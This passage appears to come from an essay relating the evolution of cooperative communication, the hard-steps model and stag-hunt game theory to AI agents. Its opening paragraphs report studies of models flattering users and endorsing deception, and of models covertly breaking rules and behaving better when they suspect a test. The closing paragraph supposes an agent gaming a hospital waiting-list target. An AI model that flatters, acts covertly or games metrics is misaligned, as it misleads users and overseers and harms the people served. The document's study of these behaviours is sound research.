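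*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that this extended beyond one update. Eleven leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, so a developer who trained on such ratings would reward the flattery.

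Models also sometimes conceal things from the people they work for. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested models in situations where they could secretly break a rule or withhold information. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases, and in 0.4% after it was trained to reason about written rules against deception. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and this awareness made them behave better, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

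*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) attributes models' flattery to objectives that are "completely at the mercy of the user", and suggests that real agency could be a solution. A model with its own objectives might tell the woman that her business plan is bad, but it might also mislead her for its own reasons. The same paper warns that a deceptive model with true agency would create risks that benchmarks alone don't capture.

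People who flatter and lie can still want to inform others, so these failures can't show that models lack that motive. But models' flattery follows approval fairly closely, and much of their training rewards approval. For now, trained helpfulness seems to be a good substitute for the wish to inform when people want accurate answers, but an unreliable one when they don't.

### Libraries, markets and agents

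It may be a mistake to look for a motive in the model. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that these models are technologies of the same kind as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many producers and buyers know, and people can use it without understanding the details. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text and lets people reorganise it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers.

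If that is right, the wish to inform belongs to the writers. An encyclopedia article about bats exists because somebody wanted others to know about bats, and the model passes on a version of the article, as a library would. Farrell and colleagues also explain why users think they are talking to someone. They argue that people have always passed on information through invented characters, and that chatbots are "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

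They described intelligent agents as perceiving and acting on a changing world, revising their models of it as evidence comes in, and designing new goals. They saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do this one day, but in early 2025 they considered all existing systems far from it.

Agents that work for hours at a time have made this harder to maintain. An agent looking for a fault in a program runs it, reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again. This has the same form as the loop by which Tomasello defines an agent. Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which AI systems can have to some degree, and such a system has some of that capacity. Farrell and colleagues had observed that even the newest models regularly started from a dialogue with a user. The agents in METR's report still had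 an assignment, but hundreds of them coordinated without being told to.

A defender of the cultural-technology view can reply that the loop belongs to the software around the model, and that the goal comes from a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, but whose objectives remain grounded in human design and use. The location of the loop doesn't seem very important, since the model still chooses what to try after each error message. The origin of the goal matters more, but it isn't decisive either, since an employee who spends her day on other people's assignments is certainly an agent.

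The two descriptions are also compatible. A company is a social technology for coordinating people, and it pursues goals. Similarly, a model's knowledge can come from millions of writers while the system built around the model pursues a task. Farrell and colleagues are right about where the knowledge comes from, but "not an agent" no longer fits many of the systems built on these models.

An agent may still lack the informative motive. Apes are rational agents in Tomasello's series, but they point mainly to get things for themselves. A language model agent that messages another because it needs a file is also making a request. To test for the informative motive, researchers could adapt the experiment in which chimpanzees and two-year-olds could point to a hidden tool. They would give two agents separate tasks and scores, let one come across a file that only the other needs, and see whether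 it shares the location when doing so takes time and doesn't raise its own score. An agent whose post-training rewarded helpfulness might well do so. Comparing it with a copy that had the same pretraining but was rewarded only for finishing its own tasks would show how much of the behaviour came from rewarding helpfulness.

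## Whether a step that was hard for evolution is hard for engineers

Language models may still lack a wish to inform and a reliable ability to work jointly. If evolution hardly ever produces such things, engineers may struggle to produce them too, and progress in AI could stall for lack of them. As an argument, this needs five premises:

1. The rare innovation behind language was social.
2. It was a hard step, with an expected waiting time longer than a planet stays habitable.
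3. What made it hard for evolution also makes it hard for engineers.
4. AI lacks it.
5. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, needs it.

This argument is a reconstruction that joins claims from psychology, astrophysics and AI forecasting, and neither Tomasello nor the people who study hard steps defend all of it. Comparisons with apes give some support to the idea that the innovation behind language was social, though syntax remains a rival explanation. Tests of language models only partly support the claim that AI lacks this social ability. The remaining questions are about the timing of evolution, what made the step hard, and what AI would have to do.

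### Why unlikely steps look evenly spaced

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the hard-steps model in 1983. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he explains it with a die. Throwing two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy for someone who has hundreds of throws but counts as hard for someone who has only a dozen, and so about a one-in-four chance.

Most planets never complete a hard step. Nobody would be here to ask about the steps that led to people if Earth hadn't completed them all, so the fact that they happened is poor evidence that they were likely. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this an observation selection effect. Even if only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produced human-level intelligence, everyone able to ask how likely that was would live on one of those planets.

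The dates of the steps are more informative. Suppose a planet is habitable for a time *T*, and *n* hard steps have to happen in order. On the few planets where all of them happen, the average date of step number *r* is

*rT* / (*n* + 1).

If five hard steps all happen within 6 billion years, they happen on average at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion years, which leaves a billion years at the end. Earth is in roughly this position, since Carter estimates that five-sixths of its habitable time has gone. His best fit is five hard steps if they all happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars.

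The spacing between steps doesn't depend on how hard each step is. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even a lock that would take a million years on average takes about 12 to 18 minutes in the successful attempts, because anyone who needed longer ran out of time.

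Watson's best guess in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008) is that there were four hard steps. A press release from his university, *Is there anybody out there?* (2008), lists them as single-celled bacteria, complex cells, specialised cells that allow complex life, and intelligent life with an established language. It puts the chance of each step at 10% at most, so the chance of all four is at most 0.01%.

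Watson's list of steps includes language, but that choice doesn't follow from the mathematics. The model gives only a number of steps and rough dates, which people then match to events they already consider important. Carter describes the last step as the arrival of very large-brained animals, which fits the dates just as well.

### How many hard steps fit into six million years

Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. They don't give a calculation, but a rough one is easy.

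Suppose there were five hard steps over 4,000 million years, and the last was recent. The other four could have fallen at any time in that period with equal probability. Each has a chance of 6/4,000 of falling in the last 6 million years, so the chance that at least one did is about

4 × 6/4,000 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Three hard steps would fall in those 6 million years only if two of the other four fell there too, and the chance of that is about 1 in 74,000.

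Mind-reading, cooperative motives and syntax are therefore unlikely to all be separate hard steps that our ancestors took after the split. Some mind-reading is probably older, since apes keep track of what a rival has seen. One of the three may have been hard and made the others easy. If the hard step was the wish to inform, grammar may have developed readily once people had things to tell each other. A Chomskyan can argue the reverse, that syntax was the hard step and the wish to inform followed easily, and the calculation can't settle which is right.

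It also allows for steps that were difficult in the ordinary sense. A change with an expected wait of a million years is rare but not hard in Carter's sense, and several such changes could fit between the split and the first languages. Arnon and colleagues' view of language as a combination of many capacities doesn't require any rarer change.

The hard step may also have come much earlier. Shulman points out in the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that octopuses and crows became clever separately from our ancestors. Since evolution produced that much cleverness several times, it was probably not a hard step for animals that already had nervous systems. But the common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to extend. If that was the hard step, our ancestors could have acquired language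 without another one.

The calculation assumes that each step is permanent, but a small band with a new ability can die out and take the ability with it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the lineages that succeed will tend to have completed the vulnerable steps quickly, before anything could undo them. The 0.6% figure is therefore too low. They think plausible rates of catastrophe change the picture only modestly, but they have asteroids in mind. The effect could be larger for a band of a few dozen people, which is much easier to wipe out than a phylum.

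The calculation also treats Earth as a random pick from the planets that have observers. Some philosophers prefer the self-indication assumption, under which one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with many observers. This makes it very likely that intelligence evolves easily, regardless of the fossil record. However, it also means that anyone who thinks there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist, and many people would rather give up the assumption.

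### Whether there were any hard steps

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps. An innovation that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out, or the first species to manage it may have taken over the opportunities a second would have needed.

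One explanation for humans' late arrival is that the planet had to change first. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88% of today's level. The atmosphere permanently reached the level people need only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. If our ancestors could not have evolved before oxygen rose, their evolution may not have been unlikely, even though it happened late.

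Mills and colleagues argue that other animals have precursors of nearly every ability that seems uniquely human. They add that several human species may have had something like our intelligence before ours drove the others to extinction.

This part of Mills and colleagues' case is weaker than the geological part. Precursors in other animals don't show that little else had to evolve for language, and nobody has found another species with language. Even if Neanderthals talked, that would count as a second origin only if the ancestor they shared with us did not. Oxygen can't explain the timing of language, because there was enough of it for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

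Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that each great change might have happened only once conditions were right. But the gaps between the changes are roughly equal, and about as long as the time life on Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this, but without hard steps it seems to him a remarkable coincidence.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a position in between. He thinks some biological innovations were very unlikely, but each then took hundreds of millions of years to transform the planet. One of his candidates is oxygen-releasing photosynthesis. Once he subtracts these delays, the model suggests only two or three hard steps on the way to humans. That makes it even harder to fit two into our recent past. With three steps in all, the rough calculation gives 0.3% instead of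 0.6%.

So the hard-steps model may be right even if language wasn't one of the hard steps. The timing is compatible with one hard step between early apes and humans, but it doesn't show that there was one.

### Evolution as an upper bound

Suppose the wish to cooperate was a hard step after all. It doesn't follow that engineers will find it hard.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the argument that if evolution could produce human intelligence without extraordinary luck, then engineers, who can plan and use theory, should be able to produce it too. What evolution can do sets an upper limit on how difficult something is for engineers, but no lower limit. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for people today.

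It therefore matters why a step was hard for evolution. The difficulty may be one of design, where few brain arrangements would work and no series of small improvements leads to any of them. Or it may be one of incentive, where a workable arrangement is within reach but individuals who have it do worse than their neighbours until it becomes common. Shulman and Bostrom describe both situations, though they don't use these labels. They imagine a world in which workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, and they note that evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse.

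### The first stag hunter

The stag hunt, an example that goes back to Rousseau, shows how an incentive can block a change that would benefit everyone. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The table gives a hunter's payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
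| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

If a share *p* of the population hunts stag and partners meet at random, a stag hunter earns 4*p* on average and a hare hunter earns 3. Hunting stag pays only if *p* is above 3/4. In a standard model, where the more successful behaviour spreads, *p* changes at a rate proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(4*p* − 3),

which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 3/4. The first stag hunter goes home with nothing while everyone around her eats hare, and her way of hunting dies out. Yet if everybody hunted stag, they would all be better off and nobody would gain by switching. She could be the cleverest hunter in the group and still lose.

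Communication has a similar problem, because the ability to say words is useless unless others can understand them, and vice versa. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the two great obstacles in the history of life. The other is the genetic code, which contains the instructions for building the machinery that reads it. In both cases, a code, its interpreter and the feedback that keeps them working have to become established together.

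Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that such situations may have saddle-type equilibria. A ball rolling down a mountain ridge towards a pass reaches it only if it stays exactly on the crest, since the slightest push to either side sends it into a valley. In the same way, most populations would drift into a stable state without language. If they are right, language was hard to evolve partly because several things had to change at once.

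### How our ancestors may have got past it

Stag hunters do better if they can find each other. Suppose a stag hunter gets a partner of her own kind with probability *r*, because they are relatives or have chosen each other, and otherwise meets someone at random. Hunting stag then pays if

*r* + (1 − *r*)*p* > 3/4.

If *r* is 1/2, hunting together is better than hunting hares once half the population does it, and if *r* is 3/4 or more, it is better from nearly the first pair. If hares become scarce and hunting them yields 1 instead of 3, *p* has to exceed only 1/4, even with random partners.

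Tomasello's account of early humans includes both changes, though the arithmetic here only illustrates it. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) propose that people came to depend on foraging together, a shift that probably began about 2 million years ago and was complete by about 400,000 years ago. On their account, individuals who couldn't share the food peacefully would not get a partner next time. Both the need for a partner and the freedom to choose one make cooperation beneficial sooner.

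Foraging doesn't explain why the skills appear so early in life. One-year-olds point things out to people many years before they hunt. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy attributes this to cooperative breeding, in which mothers get help raising their children. Among other living apes, mothers provide nearly all the care, but human fathers, grandparents and others provide on average about half of it after early infancy. This help lets mothers have children closer together, so infants have to compete with siblings for attention, often from adults they don't know well. Infants who could read an adult's mood and share a smile or an interest would have got more care.

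This suggests a way round the stag hunt, although Hrdy doesn't put it in these terms. The first infant to share her interest in something only needs adults to like it, not other infants to do the same. If adults already respond warmly to babies, she benefits straight away.

Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera combine the two accounts. They propose that skills that helped infants win care lasted into adulthood and proved useful for foraging, while skills that helped adults forage began to appear earlier in childhood. Neither source seems sufficient to them alone, because winning an adult's attention is a much simpler problem than creating conventions and norms. Marmosets and tamarins also breed cooperatively but have no language.

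Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, finds two problems in the combined account, at least if one reads it as a sequence of events. On this account, shared intentionality arises in infants when a human drive to share emotions combines with an understanding of goals and perceptions that all great apes have. But Tomasello also holds that joint attention requires two people to know together that they are attending. Each must then think about what the other thinks about her thinking, and Planer sees little or no evidence that apes can do this.

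Planer's other objection concerns bonding. For an infant's smiles to win her care, adults must notice them, enjoy them and look after her better as a result. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera assume that infants could "hijack" emotional mechanisms that adults already had, an assumption Planer considers a significant problem.

Planer proposes the reverse order, in which adults first evolved the skills and motives for foraging together, and cooperative breeding then made them appear at younger ages. This avoids both problems, but it means that the first cooperative foragers had to solve the stag hunt without skills and motives that had already evolved in infants.

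The disagreement also bears on AI, though none of these authors makes the connection. The difficulty was mostly one of incentive if apes already had the necessary understanding and lacked only the motive, but it was partly one of design if our ancestors also needed a new way of thinking about each other's thoughts. How much new thinking they needed depends on how demanding "knowing together" is. On Lewis's account of common ground, knowing together may require rather little, which would make Planer's first objection less serious.

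### What a trainer can change

Engineers choose the rewards when they train AI systems, so they don't have to wait until cooperation becomes advantageous. In a stag hunt, they can give an agent 4 points for going after the stag even if its partner doesn't turn up, pair it only with partners that cooperate, or train one network and use it for both hunters, so that both have the same dispositions from the start. Shulman and Bostrom argue more generally that engineers can notice when a search is stuck and set gradually harder tests that lead past the obstacle.

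Difficulties of incentive should therefore carry over poorly from evolution to engineering. Trainers do have incentive problems of their own, though.

To reward cooperation, a trainer has to recognise it. She can easily check whether two agents caught a stag, but it is harder to check whether they had a joint goal or each just did what had earned points before. Developers have the same problem when ratings meant to reward honest help also reward flattery. Cooperation could evolve without anyone recognising it, because groups that brought home more food had more to eat.

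The stag hunt may also return after training, when agents from different companies deal with each other. Suppose one company's purchasing agents tell other companies' agents frankly what they need and what they can pay. If the others do the same, everyone wastes less time. If the others only take advantage of this frankness, the first company pays more and soon changes its agents. The trainer controls the rewards inside her company but not in the market. People have partly solved this problem with contracts, reputations and industry standards, and AI agents could use those too.

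A step that was hard for evolution because few designs work is more likely to be hard for engineers too, since they have to find one of the same few designs. But language models train on millions of conversations, and our ancestors had none to learn from when language began. Models have already picked up English grammar from this training. Words and people who understand them also already exist, so the code and its interpreter no longer have to arise together.

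Text can help engineers only with what it records. If shared intentionality depends on glances and timing, or on having a partner who can be let down, then writing preserves only part of it. Engineers would have to supply the rest in some other way, perhaps by training agents on long tasks with real partners. Nobody knows yet how well this works. But we would then expect difficulty because of what the training lacks, and we could infer very little about that difficulty from how long evolution took.

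### Which work needs a partner

Shulman defines artificial intelligence as systems that can learn almost any task people can do, which makes them "robust substitutes for human labor". By that standard, AI needs joint agency, because many people's jobs consist largely of working things out with others. But AI could transform the economy long before it could replace everybody. The following division of work is only a rough sketch.

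| Kind of work | Example | Need for joint agency |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can state the task completely and check the result | Proving a theorem, laying out a circuit | None while doing it |
| Several workers each do a part, and rules or prices connect the parts | An assembly line, a commodity market | Little |
| The partners find out what they want as they go | Planning a house with a couple who disagree | A lot |
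| The relationship is part of what the work provides | Comforting a patient, raising a child | Probably a lot |

Companies could reorganise work to suit AI, much as factories split the work of craftsmen, who had to consult each other, into steps that strangers could do side by side. Agents can also use a written record that all of them can read in place of some of the shared knowledge that human partners rely on. An agent that joins late can look up what the others decided, provided that someone wrote it down.

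Work that resists this could still hold everything else back. Suppose 30% of the time on a project goes into joint work that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the rest ten times faster. The project then takes

0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37

of the original time, so it goes about 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. If joint work takes up 10% of the time, the limit is tenfold. Either figure would be an enormous change if it applied across the economy, and people could go on doing the joint part themselves. So transformative AI probably doesn't need joint agency, although AI that replaces human teams altogether may well need it.

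Joint agency may matter more for whether such AI does what people want. An agent could be very good at shortening a hospital's waiting list without understanding why the hospital wants it shorter. It could find more appointments, or it could remove every patient who misses a phone call. A human administrator who shared the hospital's goal would know that the purpose was to treat patients sooner, and would ask if she had any doubt.
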